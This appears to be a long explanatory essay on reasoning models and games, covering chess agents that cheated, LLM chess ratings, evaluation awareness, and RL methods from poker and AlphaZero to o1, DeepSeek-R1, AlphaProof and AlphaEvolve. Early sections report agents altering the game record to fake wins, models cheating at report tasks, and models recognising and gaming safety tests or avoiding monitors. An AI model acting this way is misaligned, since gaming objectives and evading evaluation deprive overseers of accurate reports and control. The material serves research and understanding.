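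Chess may also be a poor guide to how often a model cheats at other work. In the same test, Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 5% of the game tasks but in all of those that involved writing reports or answering knowledge questions. Rates also differ widely between models, from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, one of the test's designers, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and attributes much of the variation to the details of training. The 88% figure therefore describes one model in one set-up, and a newer or more capable model could have a much higher or lower rate.

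### One objective, two action spaces

Suppose Stockfish and a language-model agent each play the losing side of the same position, with the objective of winning. Stockfish scores its legal moves, plays the least bad one and eventually loses. The agent can also look for the least bad move, though it will probably choose a worse one than Stockfish, and it can write text other than chess moves.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, it has 100,000 choices for the first token, 100,000 for the second, and so on. The number of possible strings of 100 tokens is

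100,000^100 = (10^5)^100 = 10^500

A string of 100 tokens contains 100 choices, so it is fairer to compare it with a sequence of 100 chess moves than with one of AlphaZero's 4,672 encoded moves. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, there are 30^100 such sequences, or roughly 10^148. Both sets are too large to list, and almost all of the 10^500 strings of text are gibberish. But the chess sequences can only be parts of a chess game, whereas the strings include chess moves, comments about the opponent and commands that a computer will carry out.

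"Winning" also means different things in the two systems. Stockfish's programmers built the rules of chess into it, and its search has no other way to count a win. The agent has to interpret the word "win" in its instructions. A legal checkmate satisfies those instructions, and so does a false record of a win on a literal enough reading. Omohundro's imaginary chess machine could similarly either win games or increase its internal counter of games won.

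A language model starts out predicting likely text rather than trying to win. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which could play a respectable game of chess by continuing a written record of the moves. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, started a game for it with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model replied by bringing out its own king. This was one of the worst possible replies but a likely one, because people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking and their opponents often join in. Carlini concluded that the model was producing the most probable text, which usually meant good moves because most of the games people post online are good.

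Reasoning models have since had further training that rewards them for completing tasks. They are much more likely to treat "win" as an instruction to carry out, which makes them more useful but also gives them a reason to look for other ways to win.

### How a sub-goal that nobody listed appears

Nobody at Palisade Research had to give the agents a list of sub-goals that included altering the record. A language-model agent produces its sub-goals as text, in a loop:

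1. A program called a harness assembles a text that contains the task, the tools the agent can use and what has happened so far.
2. The model continues the text by describing the situation. In a chess game, it might write that its position is lost and that the engine is too strong.
3. The model proposes a next step and writes the move or command for it.
4. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the text and starts the loop again.

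*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness of this kind for Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles. On each turn the model receives a log of events and its current task, then writes private reasoning along with its action.

The model's description of the situation affects what it proposes next, because each token depends on the text before it. After writing that normal play cannot succeed, the model is likely to look for another way to win, because people often write about problems that way and training has rewarded the model for finishing tasks. The model was also trained on a great deal of text about computers, so it can describe the game both as a contest and as data on a machine. It can combine separate pieces of knowledge into a new sub-goal, which does not have to come from a predefined list.

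AlphaZero found its own sub-goals too, such as winning a pawn, but it had only legal moves to combine.

Small risks add up over a long run of this loop. If an agent had a 2% chance of proposing a step outside the game on each turn, the chance that it would do so at least once in 40 turns would be 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Such an agent may therefore break the rules in most of its games, even though it plays properly on almost every turn.

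The experiment supports one part of Omohundro's argument. Several agents that had some knowledge of the computer and a way to act on it used it to pursue a chess goal. The experiment is not evidence that they would resist being switched off, since altering the record helped only with the current game. The agents also did not improve themselves. A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a run, and only the text it works from grows.

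### How well language models play chess

Language models only recently became competent chess players. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose its moves at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves. Those without reasoning training won 0.7% of their games on average, mostly because they failed to follow the instructions for making a move, while reasoning models won 45%. Against a chess engine, o3 at its low reasoning setting had a rating of about 758, slightly above the average for players on the website Chess.com.

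The best models of 2026 are much stronger. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, tested several in 32 games each against engines of varying strength. They placed the results on the scale of the chess site Lichess, where they also found the typical blitz (fast-game) ratings of titled players:

| Player | Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network without search | 2987 |
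| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

The rating for Leela's network comes from Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). At these ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro would score about 5% against a median grandmaster and about 1% against Leela's network, even with Leela's search switched off. Each model played only 32 games, so its rating could easily be wrong by 100 points, but the gaps between the ratings are much larger than that.

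Gemini 3.1 Pro usually plays sensible moves but plays too many bad ones. Bhaskar and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if it reduced the player's expected chance of winning by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. In 1,000 positions from ordinary human games, Gemini avoided a mistake 89% of the time. If that rate held for every move of a 40-move game, Gemini would make four or five mistakes, and players rarely recover from even one against a strong engine. Its chance of making none would be 0.89^40, or about 1%.

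Newer general models play better than those in the table, though it is unclear by how much. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranks 39 models and gives Gemini 4 Carbon a chess rating of 1648 and GPT-6 Astra 1437. At those ratings, Carbon would be expected to score about 77% against Astra. The ratings do not show how close either model is to a grandmaster, because the ranking includes no human players and sets the weakest model's rating at zero.

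Skill at one game does not reliably carry over to another either. In an earlier tournament by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was the best of 11 models at chess but lost money at poker, where it folded too many hands. GPT-5.2 won the most at poker but came fourth at chess.

Queen, in the table above, shows how a language model can play chess at a higher level. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a small language model to Leela's network so that it could use the network's internal values when choosing and explaining a move. In each round of training, the model analysed the positions that could follow its best candidate moves, a second language model combined the analyses into one explanation, and Queen learned to produce that explanation directly. This resembles AlphaZero's training, with written analysis in place of move probabilities. After seven rounds, Queen's rating had risen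 from 1782 to 2697.

Most of Queen's chess knowledge comes from Leela. Without Leela's network, an early version lost all 32 of its games. Queen's grandmaster rating also depends on who measures it. In a separate test in *CHSM8* (2026), it earned a rating of 2354 over 200 games. In that test, 6–11% of its answers were illegal or missing, so the testers had to make it choose again from the legal moves.

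The type of network used in general models can play chess well when it is trained on the game. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a chess-trained network with the design of Llama, a family of general language models. The network's estimated rating is 2630, compared with about 1750 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A general model has to use the same network for law, cookery and computer code, and its makers have little reason to spend much of its training on chess. An agent with a computer could close the gap by running a chess engine, but that would not make the model itself better at chess.

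### How sound the picture of the board is

To play chess well, a model has to keep track of where the pieces are. One way to test this is to see whether it tries illegal moves. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues built a chess harness that gives the model a text description of the current position and all earlier moves, but not a list of legal moves. A model that makes an illegal or badly formatted move gets three more attempts, with no explanation of the error, and loses the game if they all fail.

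The best Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 of these extra attempts per game, while the weakest models often needed more than ten. Most of the errors came late in the game, when positions are less familiar. Often the model's move left its king in check.

A model that rarely makes errors in ordinary games can still represent the board incorrectly. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested for such faults using an opponent designed to expose them. They trained 24 networks to predict the next move from the moves so far, without ever showing them a board. These chess-only networks had 86 million adjustable values, far fewer than a general language model, but learned in a similar way.

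Balogh and Jelasity call a model *sound* if, after every possible legal sequence of moves, the next move it chooses is also legal. Nobody can check every sequence, but a single counterexample proves a model unsound. To look for one, they have the model play Black against an opponent that makes only legal moves. Each turn, the opponent picks the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

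On ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time, but none of the 24 networks played only legal moves. The opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of attempts against a network trained on ten million random games, and in just under 40% against one trained on 16 million human games. When the researchers began each game with 60 random legal moves, so that the position looked nothing like a human game, the second figure rose to 86%. That network had apparently learned what usually happens in human games better than it had learned the rules.

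The researchers then used probes, like those in the studies of Leela and AlphaZero, to read the position of each piece from the networks' internal values. If a network uses this internal board to choose its moves, positions that confuse the probe should also lead to illegal moves. But an opponent that tried to confuse the probe was usually much less effective at causing illegal moves than the one that aimed for them directly. For the networks with the most training data, more than four out of five of the illegal moves it did cause were also illegal on the probe's board, so the network made those moves even though it contained the information needed to reject them.

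Finding a representation of the board inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves. The evidence for look-ahead in Leela is stronger because Jenner and colleagues changed Leela's internal values and found that its choice of move changed too. Leela also has an easier task, since its input includes the current board. Balogh and Jelasity's networks all had the same basic design, so networks with other designs might do better.

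The evidence for general language models is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Carlini gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct chess puzzles preceded either by the moves of the real game or by a bizarre but legal sequence that led to the same position. It solved half as many with the bizarre sequence, although the correct answers were identical. The odd moves may have made it track the board less accurately, or they may have led it to predict the moves of weak players. *ChessQA* (2025) also describes tests in which language models fail to work out the exact position after a long series of moves.

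An agent's picture of a computer may be just as unreliable, but its mistakes in using the computer are often easier to correct. When a command fails, the agent can usually read an error message and try again, whereas a chess move that loses a rook produces no error message and the player cannot take it back. This may be one reason an agent that plays mediocre chess can still find a way to bypass the game.

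### Measuring situational awareness

To alter the record of a game, an agent has to represent that the game runs on a computer it can use. It does not need to represent that it is a language model or that researchers are observing it. Representing those facts is part of situational awareness, and it matters here because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

Researchers often measure one part of it, called evaluation awareness, which is the ability to tell a test from real use. One method is to show a model a mixture of tests and records of real use and ask it which are tests. The score has to account for the proportion of tests, because if 90 of 100 examples are tests, a model that always answers "test" is right 90% of the time without being able to tell them apart. Another method is to read the model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions that the situation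 might be a test. A third is to change how realistic a scenario looks and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

By these measures, the ability to detect evaluations is spreading. In June 2026, the laboratory Neo Research reported that several Chinese models, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, can recognise an evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that their evaluation awareness rose within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American models. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

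A remark like that is weak evidence of situational awareness, because many test scenarios are obviously artificial. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it, so the absence of a remark proves little. AISI found that the models it tested rarely acknowledged cheating in their written working, so the working is an incomplete record of what influences their actions. Mazeika told IT Brew that training may accidentally teach models to avoid monitors, if models that escape notice receive more reward. A model trained this way might mention tests less often even as it became better at recognising them.

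Evaluation awareness could bias the chess results in either direction. A model that recognised a safety test might play properly and lose, which would make the measured rate of cheating too low. But an unbeatable opponent and access to a command line also look like a hacking puzzle, and a model might conclude that the researchers wanted it to find the trick. The measured rate would then be higher than in ordinary work. To separate these effects, researchers could give the same agent two versions of an equally hopeless task, one that looks like a puzzle and one that looks like ordinary work for a real customer. A large difference in the rates would show that the agent responds to whether a task looks like a test.

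## How methods from games entered general language models

The agents that altered their chess records ran on reasoning models, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning. The best-known successes of reinforcement learning had been in games. Researchers reused parts of AlphaZero's training method, such as learning from trials with a definite result and using more computation before making a decision, and applied them to networks that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing. They did not transfer AlphaZero's weights, which still only turn a board position into move probabilities and a forecast of the result.

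### From poker to o1

Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the reasoning model o1, traces his interest in thinking time to a defeat at poker. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, recalls that in 2015 his team at Carnegie Mellon University challenged four leading professionals to 80,000 hands. The team's program, Claudico, lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. (The big blind is a compulsory bet that players use as a unit for their winnings.)

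In a TED talk transcribed by VoiceTube, Brown says the program had played almost a trillion hands in three months, while the professionals had played perhaps 10 million in their lives. But it made every decision in about 10 milliseconds, whereas the professionals stopped to think about the hard ones. Brown then tried giving a bot 20 seconds to think about a hand. According to TwinMind's summary of the talk, this helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times as long, and he at first thought the result was a bug. The comparison is presumably an extrapolation, because he had scaled up his models only about 100 times in his first three years of doctoral research.

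Brown's later program Libratus planned during play. In *AI for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown reports that it beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. Its successor, Pluribus, reached superhuman level in poker with more than two players.

Brown points out in Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, a podcast with members of the o1 team, that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo also depended on thinking time. It took about 30 seconds per move, and without that time it was weaker than the best human players. Its tree search did not work for poker, because Go players see the whole board but poker players cannot see each other's cards. The value of a poker bet depends partly on how often the player would make the same bet with a weaker hand, since a player who never bluffs reveals a strong hand with every bet. Poker programs therefore had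 to consider all 1,326 pairs of cards that an opponent might hold. Omaha, a version of poker with four hidden cards, has 270,725 possible hands, and Stratego, a board game with 40 hidden pieces, has far too many arrangements to list. Brown argues in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* that general reasoning techniques are a better use of effort than a new method for each game.

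In an interview with Imbue (2023), Brown, then at Meta, observed that developers were spending ever more on training language models, while the cost of using a model stayed fixed. That cost stopped being fixed with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, except that it used reinforcement learning to make the model reason before it answers. The reasoning is ordinary text, so the same procedure can be applied to any problem that people can put into words.

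Hunter Lightman, another member of the team, told Sequoia Capital that he became convinced when he saw the model backtrack. When it got stuck, it would write that something was wrong, then go back and try another approach. He had not expected this from a network that predicts one token at a time. Backtracking has some of the effect of a tree search, but the model does it by writing more text instead of running a separate search program.

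Brown expects extra thinking to help most when an answer is easier to check than to find. Someone solving a Sudoku can quickly recognise a correct solution, so more time will eventually produce one, but thinking longer won't help someone name Bhutan's capital if they never learned it. He also thinks the underlying model must already be good enough, and guesses that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have gained almost nothing from extra thinking.

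This account comes from a participant, and outsiders cannot check how much poker influenced o1 without details of the model's training. The account supports the modest claim that poker gave Brown good reason to expect large gains from thinking time. The planning algorithms used in poker were not carried over to o1.

### How DeepSeek-R1 learned from checkable answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a full description of a comparable method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion adjustable values that had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. The researchers turned it into a reasoning model, R1-Zero, without showing it any worked solutions written for the purpose. Each training step had four parts:

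1. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic, with its working before the final answer.
2. A program scored the answers. It compared a mathematical result with the known one, or ran computer code on a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its working and its answer in the right places.
3. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other answers to the same question.
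4. It made the text of the better answers more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable, with limits on how far the model could change.

The third part gives the algorithm its name, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It calculates an *advantage* A for each answer i from its reward r:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a routine one. If all four are wrong or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns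 nothing about how to solve the problem.

AlphaZero trains its network to predict the result of a game, and earlier methods for language models likewise used a second large network to predict rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, which saves a great deal of memory and computation. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls GRPO the de facto standard for training on checkable answers.

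R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the score to 86.7%. The model's working also grew longer, to thousands of tokens on some problems, although the researchers did not reward length. It began to check its steps and try alternatives, and it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

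DeepSeek's researchers call this self-evolution, but two details in their paper qualify that. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training steps, they doubled the maximum answer length, and answer length and scores both jumped. The base model's training data also included a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it probably already contained similar working.

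To test whether reinforcement learning needed text from earlier reasoning models, the researchers applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the same competition, compared with 7.9% for the version its makers had trained to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning could therefore produce a gain without such text, though the score was far below R1-Zero's.

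The base model still matters. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on AIME problems, while attempts with models of 32 billion or more succeeded. This fits Brown's guess about GPT-2. The small mathematical model's success suggests that relevant knowledge can partly make up for smaller size.

### Why tree search did not work for DeepSeek

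DeepSeek's researchers also tried the tree search that had worked for AlphaZero. They had the model divide its answers into smaller parts, used a value model to guide the search through continuations, and trained both models on the answers the search found. They hoped the search and the models would improve each other, as AlphaZero's search and network do.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives two reasons why its attempt to train a language model using Monte Carlo tree search failed. Text branches far more than a chess game does, so DeepSeek had to limit how many continuations the search could try from each point, and the search often settled on a mediocre line of reasoning. The value model was also hard to train because it had to judge unfinished answers, and since it guided every step, its errors misdirected the search. The search did improve answers when it used an already trained value model,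 but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the models.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, rewarding each correct step of the working, but it failed too. They found it hard to define a step and even harder to check automatically whether one was right, and the language model learned to exploit the scoring. They add that these failures do not show that either approach is impossible.

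### AlphaProof

AlphaProof shows that AlphaZero's approach can work in mathematics when a computer can check every step. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes this Google DeepMind system, which writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof is a series of commands. Lean rejects any invalid command, works out what remains to be proved after a valid one, and confirms when the proof is complete. It therefore gives AlphaProof the exact result of each action and a definite final outcome, as the rules of chess do for AlphaZero.

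People have written few formal proofs, so DeepMind first had to create training problems for AlphaProof. According to a summary of *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* on the training site DAIR.AI Academy, a system based on Gemini translated about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. A faulty translation could still be useful for training, because Lean can check a proof of the formal statement even if it doesn't match the original problem. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated a hundred million more.

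At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, solved a fourth. Together they matched the score of a silver medallist, according to Google DeepMind (2024). For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates many variants and trains on them before it tries the original again (Particle.news, *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind’s Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score*). This gives it more influence over its own training than AlphaZero, whose weights stay fixed during a game. But AlphaProof's engineers still set the learning method and the goal, and it practises only proving theorems.

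AlphaProof is another narrow system, although a general model helped to prepare its training data. DeepMind also adapted AlphaZero to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices, in AlphaTensor, a forerunner of AlphaEvolve. OpenAI approached the International Mathematical Olympiad differently, using a language model. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* attributes the team's breakthrough to letting the model work for hours instead of seconds.

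### What carried over and what did not

| | Chess | Proofs in Lean | Mathematics and code in ordinary text | Essays and advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules for each step | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Choices at each step | About 30 moves | Any command the system can write | About 100,000 tokens | About 100,000 tokens |
| Certain result at the end | Yes | Yes | Often, by checking the answer or testing the code | No |
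| Approach that worked | Tree search and self-play | Tree search and reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning on whole answers | Human examples and learned reward models |

The number of choices cannot fully explain why tree search failed for DeepSeek, because AlphaProof's search succeeds with a vast number of possible commands too. In AlphaProof, Lean rejects invalid steps immediately and records exactly what is left to prove. Ordinary reasoning has no such record, and a mistake in it may not show until the final answer.

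Reinforcement learning on whole answers needs only the final check, so it carried over more widely than the search did. But a language model cannot start from random output, as AlphaZero could from random play. Even two random players finish their games, and some of those games end in a win. A model that wrote random tokens would practically never produce a correct proof or program, so every reward would be zero. Language models need to learn from human text first so that some of their attempts succeed.

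Self-play hasn't carried over in the same way. Brown told Latent Space that AlphaGo's development had three stages: learning from human games, searching before each move and playing against itself. Language models have an equivalent of the first two. In a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, this means playing each option a third of the time, which gains nothing even from an opponent who always plays rock. A chess player needs that kind of strategy, but mathematics has no opponent to guard against, and Brown expects the same kind of self-play to produce very odd behaviour there.

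For essays and advice, developers usually replace the checking program with a reward model, a network that learns from examples of which answers people prefer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that a reward model is only an approximation and that training will find its weak points. When DeepSeek's researchers developed R1, the finished version of their model, they used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage, because longer use could teach the model to exploit those rewards.

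### New ability or better use of old ability

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% may reflect a new ability, or the model may be producing more reliably what it could already produce occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to distinguish these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Under this measure, a model passes a problem if at least one of its k attempts is correct.

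The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematical test when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

An invented example shows how training can make a model more reliable but narrow the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But in 128 attempts, the base model is almost certain to solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B (1 − 0.98^128), while the trained model can solve only A.

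Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the working for the hardest school problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Six different training algorithms gave similar results, so GRPO alone was not responsible. But the experiments used open models much smaller than the leading systems, and the researchers suggest that larger-scale training or work with tools over many steps might have a different effect.

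*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that training on simple sub-tasks can create complex abilities the base model lacked. Arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts and has only a 12% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 90%, it will solve the problem in 35% of single attempts and almost certainly within 128. The model could already do each step some of the time, but after training it can solve whole problems that were practically out of reach.

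Problems on which every attempt fails are harder to learn from, since they provide no reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds the limit of what a model can solve, gives it guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond that limit, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. This raised scores at both one attempt and 256 attempts for models from three families. Because the teacher supplied the new patterns of reasoning, the result is not evidence that a model can extend its range alone.

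Distillation, which Waymo uses to fit its models into cars, also works well. DeepSeek's researchers trained two versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, and the one trained on answers from R1 scored 72.6%. One model's output helped improve another, but people chose the data and ran the training.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus between the two views. When the base model can already solve a problem, training mainly makes it succeed more often, but training may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. The evidence fits this account better than either extreme. This also means that a model needs a supply of problems that are difficult but not beyond its reach to keep improving, and it will gradually run out of them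 if it trains on a fixed set.

### Whether gains in mathematics and code spread

If training in mathematics made a model better at everything, a narrow form of practice would produce general ability. R1-Zero is a useful test because its reinforcement learning covered only mathematics, code, logic and similar subjects with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1's paper compares it with the base model and with the finished R1, which had much broader training:

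| Test | Base model | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.6 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions in many subjects) | 64.4 | 68.9 | 84.0 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 89.0 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 20.1 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| CLUEWSC (what Chinese pronouns refer to) | 82.7 | 93.1 | 92.8 |
| IF-Eval (following explicit instructions) | 58.6 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

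Some of R1-Zero's gains carried over to tasks it had not been trained on, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. Its score on factual questions also rose, but the reason is less clear. Reasoning cannot supply a missing fact, so the model may have become better at recalling what it knew or simply at giving a clear answer. Reading comprehension hardly changed, and the model became worse at following instructions.

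The gains were uneven even within programming. R1-Zero did well in coding competitions but scored 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, a test of code editing. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model built on the same base model, scored 49.6%. R1-Zero's difficulty following instructions may explain part of the gap, because the test requires edits in an exact format.

R1's better results in the last column came largely from additional training, not from gains in mathematics carrying over to other subjects. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), one stage used about 800,000 examples, some unrelated to reasoning, partly to restore the model's general abilities. The final stage added preference rewards.

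Brown rejects the criticism that reasoning models improve only at mathematics and code. His example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. No program can easily score such a report, but Brown, who works for OpenAI, says the models do the task extremely well. This shows that reasoning models can succeed at work that is hard to check. It does not show that training in mathematics caused that success, because OpenAI may have trained the product on research tasks directly.

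Reasoning models played chess far better than other language models in tests by Kolasani and colleagues, which provides some independent evidence. This too is only suggestive, because some of the reasoning models may have practised chess during training. Gemini 3 Pro is strong at chess but did poorly at poker, which is a reason to doubt that better reasoning improves every skill together.

### The "Era of Experience" and its critics

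David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, believe this approach can go much further. In their account, programs such as AlphaZero discovered knowledge for themselves but could not move from closed problems with one precise reward to the open-ended problems of the real world. Language models gained breadth by learning from people but lost the ability to discover things people do not know. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to combine this breadth with the ability to discover new knowledge by learning continually from the results of their own actions.

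Their proposal depends on what they call grounded rewards, which measure the effects of an action. A person who eats a cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward, while an expert's prediction from reading the recipe is ungrounded. An agent that learns only from the expert's predictions cannot discover a good recipe that the expert undervalues. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. A neural network would choose and weight these measurements to suit the user's goal, and feedback about the user's satisfaction would be used to correct the network over time.

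That network is itself a learned reward model, a type that DeepSeek's researchers found unreliable over long training. An agent rewarded for a student's exam results, for example, might learn to predict the questions instead of teaching the subject. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such failures and correct them gradually, but they concede that nothing guarantees this. They also say that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene.

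The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* agrees that agents need contact with the world but objects that the proposal leaves out learning from people through language. DeepSeek's results support this objection, since reinforcement learning succeeded only with models that had already learned a great deal from human text. Sans, in *Entry #3*, is more hostile, accusing the two researchers of using speculative language and dismissing serious technical problems. Silver now has a financial interest in the idea. *Era of Experience* (2026), another blog post, reports that he has left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with initial funding of around a billion dollars.

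Time is a more practical difficulty. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million scored answers (10,400 steps with 512 answers each), which a computer could check quickly. If a health assistant needed as many trials and each one lasted a month, 100,000 users would take 53 months to provide them. Brown told Latent Space that slow experiments, such as drug trials, are the strongest argument for expecting progress to take a long time. Silver and Sutton accept that physical experiments could naturally slow self-improvement. This constraint is much weaker for work done entirely on computers, such as making software run faster, because a program can measure the result in seconds.

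## AlphaEvolve: a specialised search that speeds up AI training

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs. It works entirely on computers, so it does not have to wait for slow physical trials. One of its results shortened the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve uses. AlphaEvolve is therefore a specialised system that helps produce its own successor, and Google has published enough figures for a rough estimate of how much it helps.

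### How the search works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop with six steps:

1. The system takes a program from its database to improve, along with a few other good ones for inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, together with instructions and any background the user has supplied.
3. A language model proposes a change by copying out a block of the code and writing a replacement for it.
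4. The system makes the change, which produces a new program.
5. An automatic scorer, called the evaluator, runs the new program and rates it.
6. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the better programs become starting points for later rounds.

The first version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas quickly and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to contribute occasional better ones. Both models' weights stayed fixed during the search, and progress accumulated in the database.

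Novikov and colleagues give an example in which AlphaEvolve works on a program that trains a network to classify images. The current version is right 86.2% of the time. The language model proposes doubling the number of blocks in the network and changing the rule that adjusts the weights. In AlphaZero, engineers set both of these, and training did not change them. AlphaEvolve can redesign a learner, although the learner in this case is a separate program from AlphaEvolve itself.

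Evaluating a candidate can take about 100 hours of computing. At that rate, 1,000 candidates would take more than 11 years on a single machine, so AlphaEvolve runs many evaluations at once and uses quick tests to discard weak candidates early. It needs thousands of proposals, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. AlphaEvolve also gets better results as its language model improves, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger models.

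### What people decide

The user chooses the problem, writes the scorer and supplies a starting program, marking the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The program can be very crude but must be complete. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to mathematics, also describes the user as typically providing the scorer.

Writing a good scorer can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that the experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. A scorer that measured only the speed of a multiplication routine, for example, would give the highest score to one that returned zero immediately, so the scorer must also check the answers. The chess agents that altered the record of their games exploited a similar gap between an instruction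 and its purpose.

Google's staff also decide whether to use the results. AlphaEvolve's proposed change to a chip had to pass tests confirming that the new circuit still did the same calculation.

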